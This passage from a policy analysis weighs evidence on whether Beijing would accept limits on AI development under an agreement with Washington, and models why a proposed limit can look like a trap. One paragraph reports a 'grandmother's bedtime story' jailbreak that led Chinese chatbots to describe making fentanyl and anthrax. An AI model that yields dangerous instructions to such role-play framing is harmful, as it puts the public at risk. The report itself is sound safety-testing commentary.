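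Xiao also criticises Beijing for calling for technical discussions without publicly setting out an agenda for the dialogue, which left Americans to choose most of the topics. This criticism is more informative than Xiao's criticism of Washington, because criticising Beijing is harder for a scholar at a Chinese state university.

### How far to believe Beijing

In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, collected Chinese statements in favour of cooperation in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Seven of its twelve entries quote or describe officials and government documents. Some of the statements are quite specific about the danger. Xi had called in July for measures "to forestall loss of control" over AI. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023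 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

MIRI set out to show that China is willing, so it did not collect evidence to the contrary. Wasil and Durgin (2024) acknowledge the same limitation in their earlier collection, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They searched for statements that took extreme risks seriously and found them in both countries. They also found that Chinese standards on AI safety cover political content, such as text that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A Chinese official who promises "safe and controllable" AI may therefore be thinking partly of censorship.

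The China Media Project made the sceptical case late in 2025, before MIRI's memo. Its researchers tried an old trick on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, asking for dangerous instructions in the form of a grandmother's bedtime story. Within minutes, both models described how to make fentanyl and anthrax. OpenAI had closed that loophole long before, and it cancelled the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. The researchers asked why a country so committed to regulating AI was behind on such a basic precaution.

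The China Media Project also noted that China's new national framework for AI safety used the vocabulary of international safety researchers. In official commentary, Chinese experts said the framework would help "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. China's development strategy also includes releasing open models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The project therefore expects Beijing to put national advantage ahead of safety whenever the two conflict, though it accepts that other countries have to talk to China.

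The tests are worrying evidence about Chinese companies, but weaker evidence about what Beijing would do under an agreement with Washington. A government can regulate chatbots badly and still follow a rule about nuclear weapons. A promise made for commercial reasons can also still have value. As long as Beijing wants foreign customers to trust Chinese AI, it has a reason to avoid an accident that would frighten them.

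Comparing what Xi tells foreigners with what he tells his own officials is one way to judge the statements. The China Media Project argues that the domestic language is about status and competition, and its examples from 2017 and 2018 support this. But in April 2025 Xi also told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He gave almost the same list to an international audience in July 2026. This suggests that he doesn't express concern about safety only for foreigners' benefit, although it doesn't show how much growth he would give up for safety.

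MIRI cites the 2017 plan as an early sign that China would engage on global governance, and the China Media Project cites it as evidence that China wanted status. The plan contains passages that support each reading. Neither collection contains a Chinese offer to slow down. None of MIRI's twelve entries names a level of capability that Beijing would agree not to exceed, or an inspection that it would allow.

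### Why a proposed limit can look like a trap

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the trouble in Geneva arose because Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He was describing other people's thoughts, and he had an interest in explaining why his diplomacy had achieved so little. But the suspicion makes sense for a country that is behind, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

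A yearly cap on the growth of AI capability, which OpenAI suggested in 2023, would widen an American lead over China even though it treated both countries equally. Suppose that American AI has a capability of 100 and Chinese AI has 70, and that both governments agree to let capability grow by no more than 10 per cent a year. After three years at that rate, the United States would be at about 133 and China at 93. The gap would have grown from 30 to 40, and China would have promised never to close it. Beijing once denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, as a device to protect a monopoly.

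A fixed ceiling, by contrast, would let China catch up. If neither country may go above 120, the United States reaches the ceiling within two years, while China, growing at the same 10 per cent, draws level in less than six. Washington would see that as a trap. The Los Angeles Times warned that Beijing might claim to be behind to win concessions. It added that Washington now believes earlier agreements, including the one on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, put American companies at a disadvantage. Compromises between the two designs include a ceiling that rises slowly or a growth cap with relief from chip controls, but each side would need to believe that the other was not just stalling.

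If Sullivan is right, a Chinese refusal is weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept a limit on other terms. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing would accept some limit on its own development. If a willing Beijing would refuse an American proposal 90 per cent of the time, because it looks like a trap, and an unwilling one 95 per cent of the time, a refusal lowers the estimate only to 49 per cent. A proposal that restricted the United States first would be a better test. If a willing Beijing would refuse that only 40 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one still 95 per cent, a refusal would lower the estimate to about 30 per cent.

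A government that never intends to accept limits can also use suspicion as an excuse and call every proposed limit a trap. Outsiders could begin to tell whether Beijing's suspicion is sincere if it named the limit it would accept, the chip controls it would want lifted in return and the inspections it would allow. Washington could be equally specific about its "joint guardrails", which Trump has so far described only as moderate.
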